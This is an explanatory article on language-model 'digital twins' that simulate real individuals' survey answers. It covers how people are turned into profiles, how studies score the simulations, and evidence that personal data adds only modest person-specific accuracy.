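# Language-model simulations of individual people and the loss of what makes each person distinct

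## What it means to simulate a particular person

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer questions as if it were someone else. To simulate a person, researchers and companies give the model a description of that person along with a survey question or a choice, and treat the output as a prediction of the person's reply. The person may be an invented member of some group, or a real individual whose own answers can be compared with the prediction. Social scientists and market researchers hope to save time and money this way. Researchers disagree about how much of a real individual such a simulation captures.

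*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tests simulations of real individuals. The researchers paid 2,058 US adults $37 each to answer about 500 questions over four sessions totaling about two and a half hours. The questions covered demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, and included classic experiments on biases in judgment and a set of purchase decisions. One question asks whether the respondent would accept a vaccine that carries a 5% chance of death to avoid a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. The researchers set aside each person's answers to the experiments and purchase decisions, combined the rest into one long text, and gave it to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which answered the missing questions as that person.

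The model's answers scored 71.72% for closeness to the real ones, compared with 59.17% for random guessing. When the same people answered the set-aside questions again some weeks later, their second answers scored 81.72% against their first. Whether 71.72% is a good result depends on what the simulation is for and how the score works.

### Populations, types of respondent and named people

Simulating survey respondents can mean any of three tasks. A researcher may want to estimate what a population thinks, for example what share of American adults support a new tax. Errors about individuals do little harm in this task if they cancel out. A company may want to imitate a type of respondent, say a retired woman in Ohio who votes Republican, to learn how someone like that would react to an advertisement. Or somebody may want to reproduce one named person, the target person, to find out how she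 herself would answer. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates simulations of a specific individual from simulations of a persona who stands for a group, partly because impersonation and lack of consent are more serious worries when the target is a recognizable person.

Reproducing a named person is the hardest of these tasks and the one that raises questions about individuality. Suppose three people answer a question with 2, 4 and 6 on a seven-point scale, and a simulation predicts 4, 6 and 2 for them. The average and spread are right, but every prediction is wrong. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) makes the general point that shuffling a simulation's answers among the participants preserves the average and the distribution but destroys the match with each person. That mismatch is acceptable in a study that only estimates a population average, but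 not in a study that uses simulations in place of specific people.

Success at simulating a population is easy to mistake for success at simulating a particular person. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on simulated respondents, 52 of which applied simulated answers to an empirical question. By their criteria, 35 of the 52 checked only the average answer to each question, 11 checked the distribution of answers, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions. Most of the evidence in these papers therefore supports simulations of populations, even if the researchers hoped to show something about individuals.

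Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) note in *Synthetic Personalities* that researchers can pool simulations of individuals into any group they like, but cannot recover individuals from a simulated type of person. Simulations of individuals therefore look like the more powerful tool, provided they are good.

### From silicon samples to digital twins

The work began with simulating groups. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced the term "silicon samples". They used demographic details to write short first-person backstories for real participants in US surveys, including the American National Election Studies, and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, continue the text. The simulated answers reproduced many of the relationships between demographics, attitudes and reported behavior found in the human answers. The team called this property algorithmic fidelity and said explicitly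 that it did not imply an ability to simulate a specific individual.

The procedure has since become standard. As *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes it, a researcher writes persona prompts (descriptions of a person put in the model's input so that it answers as that person). The researcher then treats each reply as one draw from the answers such a person might give and combines the replies into a population estimate.

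Results for populations are mixed, as examples collected in *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) show. In a project that a consultancy ran with Colgate-Palmolive, a model wrote free-text reactions to 57 personal-care product concepts, and software converted these into ratings by their similarity to reference statements. The ratings recovered the human ranking of the products at about 90% of the reliability of people's own repeat answers. In simulations of the European Social Survey, however, the median correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name to the prompt raised it to 0.52, with large differences between questions.

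Later work simulated particular people. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI interviewer to conduct two-hour spoken interviews with 1,052 US adults. They gave each transcript to a language model, which answered survey questions as that person, and the person answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) reports that the simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own two weeks later, the result that made the first version of the study well known. Park and colleagues caution that a simulation can predict each person well and still make the sample as a whole look too uniform. Their interviews are not public, and partly for that reason Toubia and colleagues collected and released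 their own dataset.

Researchers use "digital twin" to mean a language model that is given rich data about one real person and asked to answer as that person. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) adds that the data should amount to a substantial history of that person's responses, so a simulation built only from age, sex and party does not qualify. In work on digital twins, the "base model" is the same language model without any information about the person. Elsewhere in machine learning, the term usually means a model that has not yet been trained to follow instructions. Comparing a twin with its base model shows whether the personal data improved the simulation.

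Companies now sell these simulations. Simile, a start-up in Palo Alto, raised $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion in July 2026, as Dina reported in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (2026). The pharmacy chain CVS Health has used 400,000 of Simile's twins to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. Three of the Stanford interview study's authors founded the company, after the study's design, data collection and initial analyses. Simile claims an accuracy of 85% to 99%, but those figures mean little without knowing which measure produced them.

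### How researchers score a simulation

An item is one question in a survey or test. Suppose three people answer three items on a scale from 1 to 7, and a digital twin of each person answers the same items. These invented numbers give the person's answer first and the twin's in brackets.

| | Item A | Item B | Item C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5 (6) | 4 (3) | 3 (2) |
| Person 2 | 6 (5) | 5 (4) | 1 (2) |
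| Person 3 | 7 (6) | 3 (4) | 2 (1) |

Studies can define "accuracy" quite differently. Toubia and colleagues define it as 1 minus the ratio of the mean absolute error to the range of the scale. Every twin in the table misses by one point on every item, and the range is 7 − 1 = 6, so accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. On a yes/no item, the formula gives the share of answers that match. Park and colleagues use a stricter rule for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes in which many answers are categories. They count a prediction as correct only if it matches the person's answer exactly, so the twins in the table would score zero.

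A simulation can also score well above zero on the error-based scale without any information about the person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies and found that random answers scored 0.629. Always choosing the midpoint can score higher. If real answers spread evenly over a seven-point scale, a simulation that always answers 4 scores about 0.71.

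People do not reproduce their own answers perfectly, so it seems unfair to expect a simulation to reach an accuracy of 1. Normalized accuracy is the simulation's accuracy divided by test-retest agreement, which measures how closely people reproduce their own answers when researchers ask them again later. If the second answers of the three people in the table differ from their first by half a point on average, their test-retest agreement is 1 − 0.5/6, or 0.917, and the twins' normalized accuracy is 0.833 divided by 0.917, about 0.91. In Twin-2K-500, an accuracy of 71.72% becomes a normalized accuracy of roughly 88%.

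Normalizing accuracy by test-retest agreement corrects for human inconsistency, but it also makes scores look better than they are. Random guessing in Twin-2K-500 scores 72% after normalization, so only 28 points separate it from a person's own consistency. Test-retest agreement is also not a strict ceiling. A person's second answer is noisy too, so a very good prediction of their stable opinion could in principle be closer to their first answer than their second answer is.

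Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (perfectly in step). Researchers compute it in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is across people for a single item, which compares the columns of the table. On item A, the people answered 5, 6 and 7 and their twins answered 6, 5 and 6, so the correlation is 0. It is also 0 on items B and C, so the twins' answers give no usable information about who would answer higher than whom.

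Correlation across items compares one person's row of answers with their twin's row. Person 1 answered 5, 4 and 3, and the twin answered 6, 3 and 2, for a correlation of 0.96. The correlations for the other two people are 0.99 and 0.90. These values are high because everybody gives high answers to item A and low answers to item C, so any simulation that reflects this general pattern will appear to track each person closely.

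So the same nine answers yield an accuracy of 0.833, correlations of 0.90 or more across items, and a correlation of zero across people. The gap also appears outside toy examples. Peng and colleagues found an average correlation across people of about 0.20 in their studies, and they note that the interview study reports a much higher figure because it correlated answers across questions for each participant. Both calculations are legitimate, but only the correlation across people measures the ability to tell people apart, so readers should look for it first when a claim is about named individuals.

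### Three meanings of "unique"

Even a simulation that scores well on the right measure may not capture what makes a person unique, because "unique" can refer to at least three different properties.

A person can be unique in the sense of being statistically distinguishable, meaning that the data about them fit nobody else. *Digital Voodoo Dolls* (Slavkovik, Stachl and colleagues, 2021) contrasts records such as a passport, which belongs to exactly one person, with the user profiles that computer systems keep, which many people may share. Its example of a profile is a left-handed person aged 25 to 35 who uses English and the writing program Overleaf. Being distinguishable is a fairly modest property, since a fingerprint identifies its owner almost perfectly but contains no information about the owner's opinions. Researchers can test this property most directly, by checking whether a simulation's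 answers fit the target person better than they fit somebody else.

The word can also mean that a person has characteristics that no fixed description covers. Kinzinger and Hartmann accept that no set of inputs fully captures a person and that every digital twin is by design a "lossy representation". Ahn and colleagues give the example of someone who likes jazz and dislikes cilantro more than most people do. A general account of that person's personality and demographics may include neither fact. People also change over time, and they describe themselves differently in a job interview than over beers with friends. More data can make a twin match the person more closely, but Kinzinger and Hartmann think it only needs to be close enough to be useful. That standard is reasonable for market research, but much less clearly so when the twin speaks for someone in a matter that affects them.

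Finally, a person can be irreplaceable to others. Parents would not accept a different child with the same traits in exchange for their own, and philosophers disagree about why. Replacing someone in a task is a separate matter. Olteanu and colleagues distinguish simulations that relieve people of drudgery or danger, those that stand in for people who want to delegate, and those that harm people by pushing them out of a role. All three concern what a person does, and a simulation could fill in every questionnaire a man receives without replacing him as a brother.

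A person can have one of these properties without another. Two strangers who gave identical answers to all 500 questions would be indistinguishable in that dataset, but each would still be irreplaceable to their own family. If a twin predicted every answer its target person gave, that would show the answers are predictable, but deciding whether the person could be replaced would take a further argument about what people value in one another.

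## How a person is turned into a profile

Before a model can answer as someone, a researcher has to choose what will represent that person. This representation, the fitted profile, may consist of data, text or model weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine a model's output). A profile can contain as little as a few demographic facts or as much as a two-hour interview, and different kinds leave out different information about the person before the simulation starts.

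### Where the person goes

In the simplest setup, every simulation runs on the same weights, and the information about the person goes into the input next to the question:

answer = f(shared weights, the person's text, the question)

Here f stands for the model's computation. It gives a probability for each possible answer, and the researcher takes the likeliest one or draws one at random. The alternative is to change the model itself for each person:

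answer = f(weights adjusted to the person, the question)

A milder version of this leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a vector, a list of numbers that represents the person, to its internal calculations.

Most digital twins share the same model weights and differ only in their input text. The prompts in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) are typical. They give every twin the same instructions, including the advice to use the person's data "as behavioral evidence, not as a script to copy". Each prompt then includes either the person's demographic answers alone or everything the person said.

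When the text doesn't cover a question, the model relies on patterns from its training, which are the same for every twin.

### A few facts, or none

The least detailed profile is an empty one, which leaves only the base model and nothing to distinguish one person from another. Researchers such as Peng and colleagues use it as a control.

A profile can also consist of demographic attributes. In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025), the model receives a question, the answer options and a profile with attributes such as sex, birth decade and religion, and picks the most likely option. Two people who fall into the same categories have identical profiles, so any difference between their simulated answers to the same question is random.

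A self-written paragraph lets people choose what to mention about themselves, but it leaves out whatever they forget or prefer not to tell a researcher. Park and colleagues asked their participants for a short text about their background, personality and demographics, and put it into the model's input. This text predicted survey answers no better than the demographic fields did.

### Borrowed life stories

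Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) wanted detailed life stories without having to collect them, so in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* they had a language model invent about 10,000. They used a model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, because in their experience chat models produce short, evasive autobiographies. The prompt was essentially "Tell me about yourself". In one story, the narrator is past sixty and grew up poor in the backwoods with a mother who spent the narrator's allowance on roses the day before payday.

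The stories do not always mention age or income, so the team gave the model each story, asked it demographic questions many times, and recorded how often each answer came up. They then matched real survey respondents to stories, scoring each match by multiplying the probabilities that the narrator has each of the respondent's traits. If a story yields "female" 90% of the time, "Midwest" 50% and "over 65" 80%, its score for a Midwestern woman over 65 is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. One version of the matching gives each respondent a different story, and another lets respondents share stories. Finally, the team appended each respondent's real demographics to the matched story, and the model answered the survey with that text as its input.

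The real respondent's profile includes an invented childhood and perhaps other invented details, and only the demographic fields are true of her. This can still help a simulation of a population, because the invented lives differ from one another in ways that lists of categories do not. In a simulation of one particular woman, most of the added detail is false.

*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) extends this approach with longer stories, which the model produces by answering a series of interview questions while another model checks the results. In *Anamnesis*, Yu, Suh and colleagues (2026) turned the approach into a website with a pool of 35,000 stories. A user specifies a group, the system selects stories whose inferred demographics fit, and each simulated respondent answers the survey questions in order. Each answer is added to the input for the next question, which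 encourages consistency. On three Pew surveys, this method produced distributions of answers closer to the human ones than simulations from demographic lists did. This result is about populations, and Yu and colleagues state that the system does not replace studies with human participants.

### Records of what a person said

The most common profile for a digital twin is a record of the person's past survey answers. Peng and colleagues built theirs from Twin-2K-500 by writing out each question, its type, all its options and the option the person chose. When someone had answered a question twice, they kept only the later answer, so the profile doesn't show which opinions wavered. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) uses a similar layout for residents of Baltimore, with profile facts first, then earlier survey answers, then the new questions.

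Long records take a lot of computation to process, so researchers have tried several ways of shortening them. Kinzinger and Hartmann compared a narrative summary with the raw questions and answers, using data from a German household panel. With the full set of questions, the raw history gave more accurate twins for all three models. They also ranked the questions by entropy, which measures how evenly people's answers spread over the options. A question that everyone answers the same way cannot separate one person from another. Three quarters of the ranked questions gave most of the available gain.

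Another option is to include only the past answers that look relevant. The prompt template in *Adaptive Resource Allocation for Effective and Efficient LLM Social Survey Simulation* (2026) selects those whose questions are most similar in meaning to the new one. This works if similar questions are the informative ones, which is often but not always true. For example, a person's answer about saving for retirement may be a better guide to what they buy than their answer about a similar product.

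An interview transcript is richer still, at about 6,500 words per person in the study by Park and colleagues. The transcripts stated the answer to about one in ten of the survey questions, even though the interviewer was asking about something else. For about four in ten, they gave the model some basis for inferring the answer, such as working out that a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor. For the remaining half, the model had only its general picture of the person and of people like them. A transcript omits tone of voice and covers only the topics that came up.

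Even a perfect record would describe a person only at one date. In *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) distinguishes a person's dispositions and memories, which can be copied at a given moment, from the process by which experience changes them. The argument is conceptual and Brunet has not yet tested it, but the basic point seems right for twins built from text. If someone interviewed in 2024 loses their job in 2025 and changes their mind about unemployment benefits, a twin built from that interview will not reflect the change.

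### One woman, two profiles

Ruth is an invented participant in Twin-2K-500. Her thin profile has 14 demographic fields, which record, among other things, that she is a woman in her sixties who lives in the Midwest. Her long profile adds 279 answers to personality questions, 85 from cognitive tests and 34 about economic preferences. These show that she rarely has trouble limiting her spending and that she loses interest in a brand when it becomes commonplace.

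The new question is whether Ruth would buy a box of 30 Capri Sun fruit drink pouches for $9.43, one of the purchase decisions in the dataset. With the thin profile, the model can draw only on general associations, perhaps that women of Ruth's age buy few juice pouches, and it predicts "no". It would make the same prediction for any woman whose 14 fields matched Ruth's. With the long profile, the model has evidence that Ruth is careful with money and dislikes mass-market brands. It again predicts "no", but for reasons that would distinguish her from a neighbor who spends freely.

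In fact Ruth buys a box every month, because her grandson visits on Saturdays and drinks nothing else. Neither profile mentions him. The model still answers in both cases, and nothing indicates that its answer is a guess based on other people's habits. A question about grandchildren would fix only this mistake.

### Finding the answers that matter

Ruth's long profile also has a more practical problem: only a handful of her answers bear on buying juice, and a model that receives all of them has to identify the relevant ones. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) presents a procedure that finds those answers in advance. The paper applies it to the 40 purchase questions in Twin-2K-500, in three steps.

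1. A language model takes the text of 20 purchase questions, without anyone's answers, and proposes traits that might influence them. In this study it proposed six.
2. For each of 20 people, the procedure collects the past answers that bear on each trait. It then predicts their purchases with and without this evidence, and keeps a trait only if the evidence raises average accuracy. Two traits survived: restraint in spending, which rests on four survey questions, and a taste for distinctive brands, which rests on three.
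3. The model writes a rule for when each trait applies and in which direction it pushes. A taste for distinctive brands, for instance, counts against a product only if the brand is clearly a mainstream one. The procedure compares versions of the rule and keeps the most accurate.

The researchers then made no further changes to the method and tested it on 30 other people and 20 other products. People had answered the purchase questions in two waves, so there were two sets of answers to predict. With each person's full survey history as input, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano predicted 57.3% of the decisions correctly in one wave and 55.8% in the other. With only the seven selected answers and the rule, leaving out several hundred other answers, it reached 62.3% and 62.6%. The people themselves gave the same answer in both waves 85.0% of the time, far above the twins' accuracy.

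It is less clear how much of the gain comes from knowing the individual. Deng and colleagues also fitted decision trees, which are flowcharts that sort cases by yes-or-no splits, to the same people's purchases. A tree that used product features and each person's two traits reached 68.5%. When the researchers shuffled the traits among people, it still reached 65.2%. The correct traits therefore added only about three points, and the tree with shuffled traits did better than the language model with the correct ones. The comparison favors the trees, which learned directly from purchase answers, but it suggests that most of what is predictable here depends on the product. Deng and colleagues also tried the first two steps on a set of questions about cognitive biases and detected no person-specific signal.

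### Learning to describe a user

In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) used people's conversations with AI assistants. Their "user representation" is a description in ordinary language, which goes into the input like any other text. They trained the model that writes this description.

A small model, the generator, reads a real conversation and writes a description of the person, covering both what they wanted on that occasion and how they generally behave, such as how they phrase requests and react to the assistant. Another model uses the description to play the person in a new conversation. A judge model compares the two conversations and lists what the description missed, and a copy of the generator uses this feedback to rewrite the description. The researchers then train the generator to produce the improved description from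 the original conversation alone. They repeated this over 3,200 conversations.

On 700 test conversations, a judge model scored from 1 to 10 how faithfully each simulation reproduced the person's behavior. Simulations based on the untrained generator's descriptions averaged 3.41, and those based on the trained generator's averaged 4.95. Descriptions that the far more capable GPT-5.5 wrote from an ordinary prompt led to a score of 3.90, so general ability did not make up for the lack of specific training. The trained generator used fewer labels such as "goal-oriented" and described more behavior that a simulator can act out, such as revealing constraints one at a time.

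These scores measure how well a description reproduces the conversation it came from. Predicting how the same person will behave in a different conversation is harder. For 147 people with two conversations each, Mehri and colleagues used a description of the person's behavior in one conversation to simulate the other. This worked only modestly better than using a stranger's description. Using a stranger's description instead of none brought a larger improvement, apparently because any account of human behavior stops the simulator from acting like an AI assistant.

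The descriptions retain some information specific to each person. In a separate test, a model had to pick which of four conversations came from the same person as a given one. It was right 44% of the time with the full conversations and 51% with the descriptions, compared with 25% for guessing.

### A vector or weights of one's own

The remaining methods represent the person outside the input text. A language model processes its input in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, to the next. *SteerX* (2025) describes steering methods, which compute a vector from a person's history and add it to the hidden state at a chosen layer whenever the model answers for that person. An earlier, related method in *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023) assigned learned vectors to respondents, questions and survey periods, and combined them to predict each answer.

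*VISTA* (2026) infers a compact profile of a person's values from a few survey answers, and a small additional network turns the profile into a steering vector for the tenth layer of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. As a control, the evaluation compares the person's own vector with somebody else's. On two of three datasets, the advantage of the right vector was several times the advantage that came from putting the person's answers into the prompt. However, the model no longer has access to the original answers, so if Ruth once gave an odd answer about juice, it affects the simulation only to the extent that it shifted her vector.

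Adjusting the weights goes further. To fine-tune a model is to continue its training on new data, and the cheap way to do this is to freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones, called an adapter. With one adapter per person, the total grows quickly, and each adapter has to learn from very few answers. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aplaud*, address both problems by letting people share most of the adapter:

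W = W₀ + U(Σ + C)Vᵀ

W₀ is one of the model's original weight matrices. U and V contain directions of adjustment that the researchers learned from everyone's answers, and Σ contains the strength of each. They then freeze these and learn C, a small matrix of corrections, from one person's 20 to 40 answers. C strengthens, weakens and mixes the shared directions for that person. Another small term allows for differences that the shared directions miss. Together, C and this term are about 2% of the size of a full adapter and take one to two minutes to train on a single graphics processor.

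Giving each person their own weights does not guarantee more accurate predictions, and the results vary a lot by survey. On Pew questions about trust in science, an extended version of the method got 79.7% of answers exactly right with Llama 2, an older Meta model. That was about two points better than the best single adapter shared by everyone, which got 77.8%, while a full adapter for each person got 75.5%. On the General Social Survey with Mistral 7B, another older model, the same method got only 46.1%, compared with 56.5% for the best single adapter and 51.1% for GPT-5 with five relevant past answers in its prompt.

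### Training on a crowd

Fine-tuning a model on many people's answers is different from fine-tuning it on one person's, although reports often use the same word for both. Using many people's answers produces one new set of weights that everybody shares. The model gets better at predicting how people in general respond, but its information about the individual still comes from the input text.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built Centaur, a well-known example, by training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. Each training text contains one participant's whole session, including the instructions. The team trained only small adapters, equal to 0.15% of the original weights, in a single pass through the data. They calculated the training error only on the words that record a participant's choices,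 so the model learned to predict those choices and not the surrounding instructions.

Centaur stores no profile of any participant. When it predicts a new person's tenth choice, its input contains the nine earlier choices and no other information about that person. Binz and colleagues list individual differences as a gap in their data, and would like to add facts such as age and personality traits to the input. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), which applies the same training to smaller models, the training mattered roughly ten times as much as a model's size.

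The only personal information the Socrates models receive is demographic. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments into a dataset called SocSci210. Each record contains a participant's demographic attributes P, an experimental condition c, a question o and the participant's response r, and the models learn a function F(P, c, o) → r. The main method trains the model to make the participant's actual response more likely. Another method pairs that response with a different answer to the same question from someone with other demographics, and trains the model to prefer the response from the person described.

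Both methods teach a model how answers vary between demographic groups. Two conservative 42-year-old Black women with the same income and kind of neighborhood have the same P, even if one answered 2 and the other 6. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge this. They treat F as giving a distribution of answers, and consider matching the human distribution more important for their purpose than accuracy about individuals.

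Researchers can combine training on many people's data with a detailed profile of one person. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model on other participants' interviews and answers, then gave it the target person's own interview. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, the fine-tuned models received the same prompt as the ordinary models, including the same block of earlier answers. In each case, the training changes how the model uses the text about a person, and without that text the model would make the same prediction for everyone.

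## How closely simulations match the people they copy

Three large projects have tested digital twins of real Americans, and two studies from 2026 tested simulations of people in long-running German and Dutch surveys. Their results differ widely, partly because they used different kinds of questions.

### Two hours of conversation

Park and colleagues collected the richest data on each person. A survey firm recruited US adults to fill quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each person talked for about two hours with the AI interviewer, which followed a script other researchers had written for the American Voices Project, an earlier interview study of life in the United States. Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey and a 44-item personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments.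 Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The analysis covers only the 1,052 people who finished both rounds, out of 1,458 who finished the first.

In the November 2026 revision, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answers as each person, using one of five profiles. The profiles that contain survey answers never include the question the model has to answer. Park and colleagues scored the predictions on 150 General Social Survey items and counted only exact matches with the person's first answers.

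| Source of the predictions | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer to each item | 59.3% |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Decision trees trained on other participants' answers | 72.6% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Fine-tuned open-weight model with interview and survey answers | 75.2% |
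| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Knowing someone's age, gender, race, party and ideology adds very little on this test. A simulation given those facts scores 60.4%, and a rule that gives everyone the most common answer scores 59.3%. The interview adds nine points to the demographic score. The interview and survey answers together add 12.4 points, which is 65% of the gap between the demographic score and the person's own consistency.

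The simulations based on interviews did better on facts about people's lives, such as their work and background, while those based on surveys did better on attitudes, such as confidence in institutions. The interviews may not need to last two hours, because accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript.

Training on other participants' answers to the same questions also helps, but mostly when combined with personal data. Park and colleagues fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B on other people's interviews, survey answers and responses to the target questions, which raised its score from 69.0% to 75.2%. The same model scored 62.2% when trained with only demographic information about each person.

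The decision trees are much cheaper, and they matched the accuracy of the interview simulation once they had about 200 people's answers to an item. So if a researcher can put a question to 200 members of a panel and already has their other answers on file, interviewing them for two hours adds little accuracy. Twins are more clearly useful when nobody has answered the question yet.

The comparison with test-retest agreement slightly favors the simulations, because their profiles and the answers they predict come from the same round, while the person's second answers come two weeks later. When Park and colleagues scored the simulations against the second-round answers instead, the combined simulation's score fell from 72.8% to 70.7% and the survey simulation's from 69.3% to 67.7%. Answers from the same day may share a mood or a way of reading the questions, which a simulation can pick up without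 learning anything lasting about the person.

### Where the "85%" came from

The 2024 study simulated people using interview transcripts and OpenAI's GPT-4o. It became famous for its normalized accuracy, which is the share of survey answers that the simulations matched exactly, divided by the share of their own answers that the people repeated two weeks later.

Later versions give different figures, partly because Park and colleagues dropped 27 of the 177 survey items. The interviewer had asked nearly the same questions, which made those items easy for a model with the transcript. Including them would raise the current interview simulation's score by about three points. On the remaining 150 items, the GPT-4o interview simulation has a normalized accuracy of 83%, or 86% with survey answers added, which are the figures Kinzinger and Hartmann cite. With Claude Opus 5.5, the figures are 88% and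 92%. The revised paper leads with raw accuracy and puts the normalized figures in a supplementary table.

Predicting the most common answer for everyone would give a normalized accuracy of about 75%, so 85% is only about ten percentage points better.

Upgrading from GPT-4o to Opus 5.5 added about four points to the accuracy of the demographic simulation and about four and a half to that of the combined one. The advantage of a full profile over demographics barely changed, from 12.1 points to 12.4, so the newer model made nearly everything more accurate without getting much more out of the personal data.

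### Choices with real money

Interviews and surveys did not help with the economic games. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. In the trust game, one player sends money, which triples before it reaches the other player, who decides how much to return. Participants played both roles. They also played a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate, and a game about contributing to a common pot.

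Park and colleagues put all the choices on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average error. It was 0.27 for simulations given demographics and 0.29 for those given the interview and survey answers, a difference that could be due to chance. Predicting the sample average for everybody gave an error of 0.28. When participants made the choices again, they differed from their own earlier choices by an average of 0.21.

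The simulations barely distinguished generous players from stingy ones. Within each game, the correlation across people between simulated and real choices averaged 0.11 with the full profile, compared with 0.44 between people's first and second choices. The fine-tuned model had a smaller average error, 0.24, but achieved this by predicting almost the same choice for everybody.

One reason is that the transcripts contain very little about such choices. No participant said in the interview how they would play, and a model that searched the transcripts found some basis for a guess in only 5.5% of cases. The simulations seem to have relied on the model's defaults instead. With no personal data, the model sent 50% of its money in the trust game and put 50% into the common pot. With the full profile, it sent 52% and contributed 56%, while the real participants sent 68% and contributed 74%.

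This result is a small part of the study, but it matters because many proposed uses of twins concern what people will do with their money, and self-descriptions may be a poor guide to that. However, five short games are a narrow test. Park and colleagues suggest that records of actual behavior might work better than self-descriptions.

### Distortions in the sample as a whole

Park and colleagues also examined the simulated sample as a whole, measuring how much the richer profiles reduced eight distortions drawn from earlier research. The last column gives the share of the gap between the demographic simulation and the human value that the full profile closes. For the spread of answers, the demographic simulation reaches 0.70 of the human value and the full profile reaches 0.87, so the full profile closes 0.17 of the 0.30 gap, or 57%.

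| Distortion | Demographics | Interview and survey | Humans | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average answers, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Spread of answers relative to humans | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distance between answer distributions, in answer steps | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Average strength of correlation between items | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Share of all variation along a single dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
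| Correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Size of experimental effects relative to humans | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Excess of money-maximizing choices in the games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The median share of the gap closed is 53.5%, and the fine-tuned model closes 69.3%, but every distortion is still detectable. Even with full profiles, simulated people have more consistent opinions than real people do, and their politics predicts their attitudes better than it does for real people.

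Researchers use the expected size of an effect to decide how many people to recruit, so the inflated experimental effects could lead them to recruit too few. Based on the interview simulations, they would plan for 3 to 20 people per group in experiments that need 21 to 145. The simulations did get the relative sizes of the effects about right across the five experiments, with a correlation of 0.92 for the full profile, but five experiments are too few to conclude much from this.

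The result for the games depends partly on the measure. The table includes only deviations toward the choice that earns the player most. If deviations in either direction are counted, the full profile closes 42% of the gap, nearly all of it in the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, the demographic simulations cooperated 98% of the time, the full-profile simulations 70% and the real participants 64%.

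### The same people, new questions

Toubia and colleagues built the twins in Twin-2K-500 from survey answers alone. The twins scored about 72%, which is 88% of the participants' test-retest agreement. That score is a little over halfway from random guessing to the participants' own consistency.

Peng and colleagues, a team that includes several creators of the dataset, point out that this first test did not compare the twins with simulations based on demographics alone, and that the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in humans. They also note that the hidden questions came largely from famous experiments, which may have been in the model's training data.

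For a much harder test, 23 researchers designed 19 new studies in their own fields, on subjects such as privacy, hiring algorithms, luxury goods and sharing misinformation. They preregistered 164 outcomes, publishing the list before seeing the data. Of the original participants, 1,784 took part in at least one study. GPT-4.1 received each person's full record, about 128,000 characters, and answered the same questions.

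| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here means closeness on the answer scale, as in Twin-2K-500. With a person's full record, the model was 0.119 more accurate than random answers, but it was 0.105 more accurate even without any personal data. Adding fourteen demographic facts raised accuracy by 0.012, and adding the remaining several hundred answers raised it by another 0.002, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.37).

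The benefit of personal data is clearer in the correlations. The full record raised the average correlation from 0.145 to 0.197, so the longer profile helped the model rank people. The correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes and clearly positive for 97. But 0.197 is still low, and the model reached 0.080 even without personal data, because some participants saw different versions of a question and the model's answers changed with the wording.

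The twins' average answer also differed from the average human answer, by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is roughly the error expected from asking about ten real people, which is a concern for anyone who wants to replace a large survey with twins. The experts they asked to forecast the twins' performance mostly failed to predict it.

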